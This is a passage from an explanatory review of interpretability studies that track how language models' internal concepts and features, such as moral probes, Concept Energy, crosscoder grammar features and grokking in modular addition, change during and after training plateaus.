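One result from the noise test still holds after the correction, but only narrowly. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on different texts, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The texts were fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and, as a control, writing by Darwin.

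After 1,000 further training steps, probes for moral words were 74% accurate on the version trained on stories and 75% accurate on the versions trained on Darwin and on moral statements. But the average critical noise was 7.4 for the stories, 6.9 for Darwin and 5.6 for the moral statements. The version trained on moral statements had largely memorised them, since its loss on them fell from 5.5 to 1.0. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that memorising a fixed template left the moral and neutral sentences closer to the probe's boundary.

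Activation size could also have caused this difference, because the version trained on statements had activations about 10% smaller. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the experiment, calculating critical noise directly from the distances to the boundary instead of using a fixed list of noise levels. After scaling, critical noise was 1.37 for the statement version, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The estimated difference from the story version was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The interval barely excludes zero, and the experiment still needs repeating with several random seeds.

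If the difference is real, two models with the same probe accuracy can differ in how robustly they represent a concept, so robustness could change while the accuracy curve stays flat. But the experiment compares the effects of different training texts early in training. It does not show that ordinary training changes a concept's robustness after its plateau.

### Is the lower plateau the probe's limit or the model's?

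The probe for moral meaning in context levelled off at 77%, far below the 96% for moral words. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model may encode moral meaning no better than that, or that a linear probe on averaged representations may be unable to extract more. Averaging over the words of a sentence discards much of the information about word order, which would also limit the syntax probe.

Another test on the same sentences gives a higher score. The pairs fall into four groups, according to whether their moral meaning depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three groups and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. A classifier that uses only the words scored 60% on this transfer test. The probe scored 55% on the untrained network, 78% at step 5,000 and about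 82% from step 9,000 onwards.

Transfer accuracy, averaged over the four held-out groups, was 83% at step 36,000 and 84.8% in the finished model. Reblitz-Richardson does not report which layer the earlier checkpoints' scores came from. If the layers are comparable, accuracy rose by less than two points while the training length grew about 29-fold. With 50 pairs in each group, the test covers 400 sentences, so chance alone moves a score by nearly two points. The test therefore shows no clear improvement after the early plateau.

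These results also make it less likely that 77% is a ceiling. That figure is an average over all 16 layers, including layers where moral meaning is hard to read. In the finished model, a probe on layer 7 alone scored 85.8% on ordinary test pairs. We cannot treat this gap as progress during training, because only the first figure is an average. The transfer score had already reached 83% at step 36,000, so averaging over the layers probably accounts for much of the gap.

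It is unclear what limits the score in the best layers. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the test on models with 7 and 32 billion weights. If moral meaning became easier to read in larger models but syntax did not, that would suggest that the 1B model is the limit. Reblitz-Richardson treats any other result as evidence against the probe, but scores for both concepts might rise in larger models because those models represent both better.

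Using a more flexible probe on the same model would take fewer resources, but the probe might learn the task itself rather than reveal what the model has learned. In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, small neural network probes scored almost as high on a RoBERTa with random weights as on a trained one. Changing how the probe combines the words, for example by keeping their order, would test more directly whether averaging causes the flat curve.

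### How hard does the loss push on a concept?

Probes measure the result of training. Wang and colleagues instead measured how sensitive the training loss is to a concept at each checkpoint. For each word the model has to predict, they computed the gradient g at one layer. It contains one number per activation, which gives how fast the loss would change if that activation increased slightly.

They then asked how much of this gradient lies in the directions that a probe uses to read the concept. The set of these directions is the concept's subspace. If U contains the k directions of the subspace, Uᵀg is the part of the gradient that lies along them. Its share of the total is

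π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow, and the sums run over up to eight predictions from each of 1,000 passages of text.

A subspace with more directions captures more of the gradient by chance. If the representation contains d numbers, k random directions capture a share of k/d on average. Wang and colleagues divide by this share and take the logarithm to base 2, so each additional unit means a doubling:

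engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

A probe's directions may also capture a large share because they identify particular words. The final step therefore subtracts the engagement of a control probe trained on random labels, the same kind of control that selectivity uses:

Concept Energy = engagement of the real probe − engagement of the control probe

Each Pythia-410M representation has 1,024 numbers, and the part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions, so random directions would capture 15/1,024, or about 1.5%, of the squared gradient. If the real probe's directions capture 2.9% and the control probe's capture 2.1%, their engagements are about 1 and 0.5, and the Concept Energy is 0.5. Because both probes have the same number of directions here, the random share cancels out, and Concept Energy depends only on the ratio between the two captured shares. A value of 0.5 means that the real probe captures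 about 1.4 times as much as the control.

### Repeated peaks during the plateau

Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy for 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five concerned how often words and short word sequences occur, four concerned syntax, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place. Concept Energy stayed close to zero for the first 32 steps. From step 64 onwards, it was positive in 87% of the measurements in the smaller model and 90% in the larger one. Over these later steps in Pythia-410M, the median for parts of speech was 0.38, so the concept's directions typically captured about 30% more of the gradient than the control's. The median for word frequency was about 1, which means its directions typically captured about twice as much as the control's.

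The researchers tracked the Concept Energy of each concept through training at every layer and counted the peaks in each curve. There was more than one peak in 44.8% of the curves for Pythia-410M and 45.8% of those for Pythia-1B, and some peaks came after the probe score had levelled off. Parts of speech had a single peak at every layer of both models, while word frequency had several peaks at 75% of the layers in Pythia-410M.

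Some of these peaks may be noise. Wang and colleagues rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1 before counting its peaks, so a small wobble in a weak signal can count as much as a large swing in a strong one. A word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence also had several peaks at 75% of the layers in Pythia-410M, but its median energy was only 0.08. Chance variation is roughly 0.06 for a single probe with about as many directions, though averaging over three control probes reduces it somewhat. The repeated peaks for word frequency are more convincing because its median energy of 1 is about five times the chance variation for a probe with one direction.

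Wang and colleagues also tested whether Concept Energy peaks before the concept becomes easier to read. They compared the first clear peak with the moment when selectivity rose fastest, and treated the two as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The first peak usually came earlier. The result is weaker if the first peak is replaced with the highest point of the energy curve, or with the moment when half of the total energy has accumulated on a logarithmic time axis.

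| Moment compared with the fastest rise in selectivity | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

With the last definition, the energy comes first for only four of the 12 concepts in each model. Choosing the first of several peaks favours an early date. The data support the narrower claim that some pressure on a concept usually appears before its probe score improves fastest, and that much of the pressure comes at the same time or later.

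### Does pressure on a concept mean that it improves?

A concept can have high Concept Energy without improving, because Concept Energy adds up squared gradients and so ignores whether different examples push in the same direction. If one example pushes an activation up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1, the average push is zero, but the squares add up to 2. A model could have reached the best compromise between such examples and still show the same high energy at every later checkpoint.

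Concept Energy is also a share of the total, so the share for word frequency can rise when gradients for other concepts weaken, even if the gradients for word frequency stay the same or weaken too. A finished concept may also have high energy if the model's predictions depend on it, because disturbing it would change the loss even with nothing left to learn. However, Wang and colleagues warn that high energy is not evidence that the model uses a concept, because a probe's directions may carry other information correlated with it.

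These measurements diverged for word frequency. At step 256, Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to the plain frequencies of words, and they then moved away as other information shaped them. Probes could still read word frequency well, and its Concept Energy kept rising late in training. The flat probe score didn't reflect the change in the model's behaviour, but we can't tell from the rising energy whether the representation of word frequency improved.

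Researchers could test whether a late peak in Concept Energy marks real improvement by measuring scaled critical noise at the same Pythia checkpoints. If it does, the concept should withstand more noise after the peak than before it. Both methods would still miss concepts that nobody specified in advance, so other researchers use crosscoders to find features without naming them first.

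## What changes inside a network after its accuracy levels off?

A crosscoder finds patterns that recur in a network's representations at several checkpoints. Researchers name these patterns afterwards, whereas a probe requires them to choose a concept in advance. Studies using crosscoders have found that the features supporting a grammatical skill keep changing long after the model's accuracy at it levels off. However, some of these changes may come from the crosscoder itself, and others may not affect what the model can do.

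### How a crosscoder follows a feature through training

Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each representation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Training a separate sparse autoencoder for every checkpoint would produce separate lists, and researchers would have to match features across the lists. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders, which learn one shared list, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they described as preliminary.

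In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoding to checkpoints of three language models with about a billion weights each.

1. The researchers run the same text through each checkpoint c and record the representation x(c) of every token at the middle layer. In Pythia-1B, x(c) is a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. An encoder multiplies each x(c) by a matrix specific to that checkpoint, adds the results together with a constant, and replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives one list of 16,384 activations that all the checkpoints share. The activation fᵢ measures how strongly feature i responds to the token. On average, only about 215 of the activations are above zero.
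3. A decoder rebuilds each checkpoint's representation as x̂(c) = Σᵢ fᵢ·dᵢ(c) + b(c), where dᵢ(c) is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c and b(c) is a constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible:

L = Σ_c ‖x(c) − x̂(c)‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ·‖dᵢ(c)‖

The squared term measures the error in the rebuilt representations. The term with λ penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activation and the length of its direction vector, so the crosscoder learns to use few features at a time.

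Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and a feature responds to the word "cats" with an activation of 2. Its direction is (0.1, 0) at an early checkpoint and (1.5, 2) at a late one, so it adds (0.2, 0) to the early representation and (3, 4) to the late one. The lengths of the two directions, 0.1 and 2.5, show that the feature barely exists early on and is strong later. Because each checkpoint has its own direction, a feature can rotate during training and still count as the same feature. To name a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common.

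### How removing a feature measures its effect

A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers, just as a decodable concept can go unused. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if they set a feature's activation to zero and let the rest of the network finish its computation. They used sentence openings such as "The octopi", where the correct next word is "have" and the wrong one is "has". The score is

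m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

and the feature's indirect effect is m after the removal minus m before it. If the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, m is −1.10. If removing a feature changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, m rises to −0.29, so the indirect effect is 0.81. A positive effect means that the feature was supporting the correct verb.

Because removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, the researchers estimated all the effects together from gradients, computed at ten points between each feature's normal activation and zero. They treated average effects below 0.1 as zero. To compare checkpoints, they divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints, which gives the relative indirect effect. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three checkpoints give relative indirect effects of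 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The shares leave out the overall size of the effects, since effects of 2, 6 and 12 would give the same shares. They also leave out the sign, so a feature that supports the correct verb early in training and the wrong verb later would look like one that stayed useful throughout.

Bayazit and colleagues checked the estimates by removing the ten most important features for each type of agreement, one at a time, and measuring the real change at each checkpoint. They then ranked the features by real change and by relative indirect effect. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they match exactly, averaged about 0.95 in both Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. Ranking features by the length of their directions instead gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.84, respectively. The gradient method therefore predicts the results of real removals well, but this check doesn't use the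 features' names, so it can't show whether they are right.

### Grammar features in Pythia-1B

The agreement questions came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. Pythia-1B's accuracy on them rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. It then stayed stable through 286 billion tokens, so the plateau covers more than 98% of the training studied.

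The researchers fitted a crosscoder to the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and examined the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The table gives the relative indirect effects of some of these features.

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word-piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
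| The noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Nouns made of several words | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features for particular word-pieces give way to features for whole grammatical classes, and that this shift continues after accuracy levels off. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses a linked series of sparse autoencoders and describes a similar order in Pythia-410M, where features for single tokens usually exist from the earliest checkpoints and features for groups of related words form gradually.

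Much of the shift in Pythia-1B happened before the plateau, though. Features for regular plural nouns and for plural nouns referring to people were already important at 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had just stopped rising. A separate crosscoder compared the checkpoints at either end of the plateau, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and showed less of a shift from word-pieces to classes. At 4 billion tokens, an important feature already covered both regular and irregular plurals. By 286 billion, the model relied more on a feature for prepositions and similar linking words like "by", "from" and "with". That could help with agreement when a phrase separates the subject from its verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer", but other late features responded to line breaks and first names.

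How much changed during the plateau also depends on how many features one counts. Among the 100 features with the largest effects, the important ones mostly mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, although many others mattered almost exclusively at one of the two. The list of top-ten features shows less continuity, since only one of its 24 entries is shared by just those two checkpoints and none is shared by all three.

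### Drift, reorganisation and new concepts

OLMo-1B trained for much longer than Pythia-1B. Its accuracy on the agreement questions mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations in its middle layer kept shifting until about 3 trillion. Bayazit and colleagues measured this shift with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

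A network's representations can have low cosine similarity between two checkpoints even when its predictions are the same. Suppose the next layer multiplies a representation x by a matrix W. If training rotates every representation by R and also changes W to WRᵀ, the next layer computes (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx, so its output is unchanged. A late change inside a network can be drift of this kind, a reorganisation of an ability the network already had, or a new concept, and each should leave different traces.

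| Kind of change | A new probe at each checkpoint | Removing features | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Scores stay the same | Effects stay the same once the rotation is taken into account | The same on every input |
| Reorganisation | Scores may stay the same | The effect moves from some features to others | The same on familiar tests, but possibly different on unusual cases |
| New concept | The score for that concept rises | A feature that had almost no effect gains one | Better where the concept matters |

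A crosscoder gives each feature its own direction at every checkpoint, so it can represent a feature whose direction rotates during training without adding new ones. The changes in Pythia-1B's features therefore look more like a reorganisation of how the model handles grammatical agreement than like drift. A model that recognises plurals by endings such as "-ists" could score the same on BLiMP as one that recognises them as a class. Researchers could look for a difference by comparing checkpoints on rare or invented plural nouns.

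The pattern is less clear in OLMo-1B. Some features for plural nouns, including one for people's jobs and attributes, mattered at both 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. Seven features mattered mainly at the last checkpoint. Three of these responded to line breaks, one to plural nouns for countable objects, and one to punctuation or conjunctions after names, while the other two had no label. A feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at 4 billion tokens, although Pythia-1B acquired a similar one late. Bayazit and colleagues note that OLMo-1B may retain surface-level features more than Pythia-1B does.

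Bayazit and colleagues also report a late change in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Its accuracy was similar at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but at the later checkpoint English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features. They interpret this as separate features for each language merging into common ones. At least seven of the features shared by English and French matter mainly at 341 billion tokens, but two of these detect punctuation or brackets, and the others have no label. The overlap is evidence of reorganisation, but it doesn't show that the model had formed shared grammatical concepts.

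A feature's effect can also change when later layers change. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues studied the output layer, which turns the last representation into a score for each possible next word. They gave Pythia-1B the opening "The keys to the cabinet". At training step 1,000, the model's output layer scored the wrong verb, "is", higher than "are". When they passed the same representation through the finished model's output layer, "are" scored higher.

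In Pythia models, the output layer changes most between about steps 500 and 1,600. Each step processes about two million tokens, so this falls between 1 and 3 billion tokens, while agreement accuracy was rising. Changes in the output layer may therefore explain some of the difference between the features at 1 and 4 billion tokens, but they are less likely to explain what happened during the plateau.

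### How many features appear late?

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through much more of the training run. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000. Their largest crosscoder, trained on Pythia-160M, had 98,304 features.

Most features fell into two groups. Some existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form at about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Before then, the model mainly learned how often individual tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens occur, which accounts for much of the rapid early fall in its loss. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase. The same pattern appeared in two further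 Pythia-160M runs with different random starts and, with small differences, in a GPT-2 model.

The paper plots when features peak but doesn't count how many arise late. Its figures on how long features last do limit that number. Most of the features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, which means at least 20. Only 19 checkpoints come from step 3,000 or later, so a feature that first appeared then could not be present in 20. Most of these features must therefore have appeared by step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens. Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement levelled off at about the same point.

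A minority of features, including some important types, formed much later. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a token appears for a second time and help the model predict whatever followed it the first time, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. So did features that respond throughout passages of a particular kind. These later features are better candidates for new concepts than the changes in Pythia-1B's agreement features, because they start from a very low level. Accuracy on a grammar test could stay flat while they formed, since a model can make most verbs agree without detecting repeated text.

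Ge and colleagues also had another language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across varied contexts). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31. Peak time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity, and many simple features peak late.

Existing features changed too. Almost all of them rotated sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They kept rotating slowly for the rest of training, which could be drift. The relative importance of Pythia-160M's agreement features also changed. Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark a phrase between the subject and the verb, or the end of such a phrase. Three of these later features each had the largest effect on the answer at different times.

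In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) also found that features appear at different times. They examined sparse autoencoder features across checkpoints and model sizes, and those for particular subjects appeared only after certain points in training and above certain model sizes.

### Could the crosscoder create the changes?

Some features that seem to belong to one checkpoint may also exist at others. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the original Gemma 2 2B model with the version trained for conversation. Their crosscoder, which used the same kind of penalty as Bayazit and colleagues' loss, found 3,176 features that appeared to be unique to the conversational version, but most of them failed a test of whether they were unique to it.

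The penalty can produce misleading results in two ways. Because it grows with the length of a feature's direction, training may shrink that direction to zero in the model where the feature is weaker, even though the feature is still there. The crosscoder may also reconstruct the same concept from one feature in one model and from a different combination of features in the other. Minder and colleagues largely avoided both problems with a crosscoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and does not penalize length.

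Relative indirect effect doesn't remove this problem. If the crosscoder has shrunk a feature's direction to zero at one checkpoint, removing the feature there changes nothing, so its effect is zero too. The feature for "man" in Pythia-1B may be an example, as its share falls from 0.52 to 0.01 and then returns to 0.46. It seems more likely that the crosscoder rebuilt "man" from other features at 4 billion tokens than that the model stopped using the feature and started again. Minder and colleagues did not test checkpoints from ordinary training, so nobody knows how many of the late features in Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B result from this shrinking.

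A larger crosscoder can also split one concept into several features that follow one another during training. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long passages with repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. When they enlarged the crosscoder from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the number of such features grew, although nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one at a time. They suggest that the model refines when the concept becomes active. That would be a reorganisation of one concept, but someone who only counted late features would mistake it for several new ones.

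Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder also misses a good deal of what the model uses at the end of training, where late features would be. When they replaced Pythia-1B's middle-layer representations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute the smaller increases at early checkpoints to the high loss those models already had, but the increase at 286 billion is still large.

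The features' labels are uncertain as well. Eight of the 17 important features in the comparison of 4 and 286 billion tokens have no label. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, likewise found that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One feature is labelled as responding to line breaks, but it affects the answers to the agreement questions, which are short sentence openings, so it probably does something else as well. All of Bayazit and colleagues' evidence also comes from a single middle layer of each model, so a feature that seems to disappear may have moved to another layer.

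### Better answers with a flat error signal

Other studies find improvement without the internal change one might expect. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a later stage of training, in which a language model writes out solutions to problems and is rewarded when the final answer is correct. Across 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, from step 200 to step 2,600, the model's first-attempt accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

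The researchers also tested whether the model became better at representing mistakes. They planted an error in a correct solution, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and trained a linear probe to detect the error from the model's representation of a later step that depended on it. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across the 13 checkpoints, the score for this type of error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range slightly smaller than the margin of error for a single checkpoint. Results for two other types of error were equally flat.

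A flat result could mean that the method cannot detect changes, so Bangera and Gupta ran a positive control by training probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the intermediate steps of the solution. The near-chance scores are stronger evidence than the flat error signal that the intermediate steps were stable in this model, because these probes can pick up any linear difference between checkpoints, not just differences related to errors.

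In further checks, the error signal was also stable at 16 of 17 layers and at six positions in the solution. These checks add less than they seem to, because their larger sample raised the probe's score to 0.98 at the best layer and to more than 0.99 at four of the six positions, which left the score almost no room to improve.

The gain in accuracy was also small. When the model always chose its most likely next token, its accuracy on 200 problems rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, or four problems. Of 128 problems, the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three problems. Bangera and Gupta argue that the model already knew how to solve the problems and learned to put its best solution first. The results fit that explanation, but such a small improvement might need only a small internal change, which their probes could miss. The first checkpoint came after 200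 steps of this training, so the study doesn't cover what happened before then.

### Opposite trends in OLMo 3 and Apertus

If better performance always produced the same internal change, researchers could use that change to tell whether a network was still learning during a plateau. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, looked for such a pattern in seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B. They used exam questions from five subjects that rely mainly on knowledge, such as anatomy, and five that rely mainly on reasoning, such as formal logic. At each layer, they measured how far apart the two groups of representations were:

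separation = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (V₁ + V₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average representations of the two groups, and V₁ and V₂ measure each group's spread around its average. The table compares the first and last checkpoints, with the separation and probe scores averaged over layers.

| Model | Accuracy, knowledge | Accuracy, reasoning | Separation | Linear probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 28.3% → 58.5% | 27.9% → 46.0% | 0.275 → 0.156 | 0.814 → 0.849 |
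| Apertus 8B | 26.0% → 62.1% | 25.4% → 43.3% | 0.252 → 0.323 | 0.790 → 0.795 |

Both models became much more accurate, but the two groups of representations moved closer together in OLMo 3 and further apart in Apertus. Neither trend was steady. For example, between two neighbouring checkpoints of Apertus, accuracy on the reasoning subjects rose from 33.5% to 38.3% while the separation fell from 0.306 to 0.255. In OLMo 3, a linear probe became slightly better at distinguishing the groups even as the separation fell.

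Each trend comes from a single training run, and the runs are not fully comparable. The OLMo 3 checkpoints include later stages of training, one on long documents, while the Apertus checkpoints cover only ordinary pretraining. The measure may also have little to do with reasoning. In a related test on five finished models, a classifier given only the text of the questions distinguished the groups almost as well as a probe on the representations. The opposite trends may therefore reflect how each model came to represent the vocabulary and subject matter of the questions.

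## Can a concept appear or disappear long after training seems finished?

The late changes inside Pythia and OLMo barely changed their accuracy on grammar tests. In other experiments, networks that seemed to have stopped changing later switched to a completely different way of doing the task, and gained or lost an ability as a result. The clearest cases come from very small networks trained on arithmetic, and researchers disagree about whether anything similar happens in language models trained on ordinary text.

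### Grokking in modular addition

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables of calculations, leaving out some entries to test them on. In some cases, accuracy on those entries rose from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted its training data, which the researchers called grokking. They also found that networks trained on smaller datasets needed more training before they generalised.

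The best understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on some of these sums, without giving it the rule, and tested it on the rest. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that training accuracy soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the other sums stayed low (guessing gets less than 1%) until it jumped much later.

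Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, so that the number a has the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

On a circle with 113 positions, 126 and 13 are the same point, so adding the angles automatically gives the sum modulo 113. The network does this at several frequencies, and the correct answer is the one that matches the result at all of them.

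### Measuring progress during the flat stretch

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they used two measures to look for the same method in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only the key frequencies, which shows how well the general method would do alone. Excluded loss is the error when they remove those frequencies, which shows how well the network does without the general method. Both measures changed steadily before held-out accuracy jumped.

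The training run therefore has three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. In the first phase, the network stores answers. In the second, the general method grows alongside the stored answers, which interfere with it on new sums. Accuracy rises suddenly at the end of this gradual process. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the rise comes during cleanup, when the stored answers have weakened enough for the general method to compete with them.

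As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers can define these measures only after taking the finished network apart. They can then apply the measures to earlier checkpoints, but a researcher looking at a flat curve halfway through training wouldn't know which frequencies to measure.

Grokking's flat stretch also differs from the plateaus in AlphaZero and the language models. A network that scores 100% on its training sums and close to chance on all others clearly hasn't learned to add. The chess and grammar concepts, however, levelled off at high scores on inputs the networks hadn't trained on. Grokking shows that a network can keep learning while its curve is flat, but not how often this happens when the curve is flat near the top of the scale.

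### Why one solution replaces another

A network that already gets every training example right has little error left to correct. The usual explanation for why it changes anyway is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

total = training loss + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with smaller weights has the lower total.

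Suppose, for example, that each memorised sum adds 1 unit to the squared weights, while the general method adds 1,000 units however many sums there are. With 3,000 training sums, switching to the general method reduces the total by 2,000 units. With 1,100, it reduces the total by only 100, so the pressure to switch is weak. With 500, memorising adds less than the general method. This would explain why networks needed more training on Power and colleagues' smaller datasets.

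It also suggests that the switch can reverse. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues (2023) predicted and then confirmed two related effects. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, held-out accuracy rises late but stops short of perfect.

The delay can be avoided, even on arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) compared the losses of networks with weights of different overall sizes. Training loss was low whenever the weights were large enough, but test loss was low only when they were of intermediate size. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise only much later, after its weights have slowly shrunk towards the intermediate range. By controlling the size of the weights,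 they produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic-like data.

A better starting point can also remove the delay. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller, weaker network until it did somewhat better than chance, then copied its input embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each input) into a larger network. The larger network generalised without the delay.

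Weight decay isn't essential to delayed generalisation either. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds the delay without it in a simple mathematical model with one useful feature among irrelevant ones. When the model has barely enough capacity to fit all its training examples, leftover effects of the irrelevant features can keep test accuracy below a threshold even after the useful feature's weight is nearly right. Anyone who dates the concept by when accuracy passes that threshold would then date it too late.

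### Transferable grammar after good task performance

An experiment on pretrained language models comes closer to the plateaus in this field, because the score levelled off early at a good level. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted to separate a model's knowledge of a grammar from its familiarity with particular words. They used three tasks in which the model translates sentences into a formal notation.

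- Task A trains the model on one grammar and one set of words.
- Task B uses the same grammar with different words. Its training sentences are too simple to teach the whole grammar, with at most two levels of nesting, while some of its test sentences have up to 12.
- Task C has the words of task A, but reverses the order of the output.

If a model learns the grammar in task A, it should then do better on task B. Training on task C should not help. The table shows the percentage of task B test sentences that each model translated exactly right after training briefly on task B.

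| Model | Task B only | Task A first | Task C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, pretrained on text | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT2-Medium, pretrained on text | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| T5-Base, random weights | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT2-Medium, random weights | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The pretrained models carried the grammar over to new words. The results for task C rule out the simpler explanation that any practice with this kind of translation would have helped.

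To see when the grammar became transferable, An and colleagues saved a checkpoint of T5-Base every 1,000 steps during task A and trained each one briefly on task B. The model reached 90% of its best score on held-out task A sentences early. Task A training had to continue for another 48,000 steps, or 384,000 training examples, before the task B score reached 90% of its best. The task B score rose faster after the model had become good at task A. An and colleagues call this "memorize-then-abstract". In the memorising phase, the model seems to have relied on patterns tied to the words of task A. It wasn't just storing individual answers, as in modular addition, because it could already translate new task A sentences.

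The exact length of the gap is uncertain because the task B score fluctuated a lot early on, and a model at 90% of its best score on task A still has something to learn there. But neither problem easily explains a gap of 48 checkpoints. In this case, a high and nearly level score on held-out examples hid the fact that the model was still developing a more general form of the same skill.

The effect was almost absent in models that started with random weights. They scored more than 98% on held-out task A sentences, yet training on task A raised their task B scores by only about two points. Longer training on a narrow task may therefore not be enough to produce a transferable concept in a model without broad pretraining. The amount of data also mattered. Increasing the number of task A examples from about 300 to 3,400 raised T5-Base's task B accuracy by around 50 points, while a further 200-fold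 increase added around five.

### Does delayed generalisation happen in ordinary pretraining?

Grokking experiments usually repeat a small dataset hundreds or thousands of times, but a language model reads most of its training text about once. Each new batch is therefore close to a held-out test, and memorising old text lowers the loss on new text only where passages or facts recur. Language model training has no obvious equivalent to the first phase of grokking, in which a network reaches perfect training accuracy without generalising.

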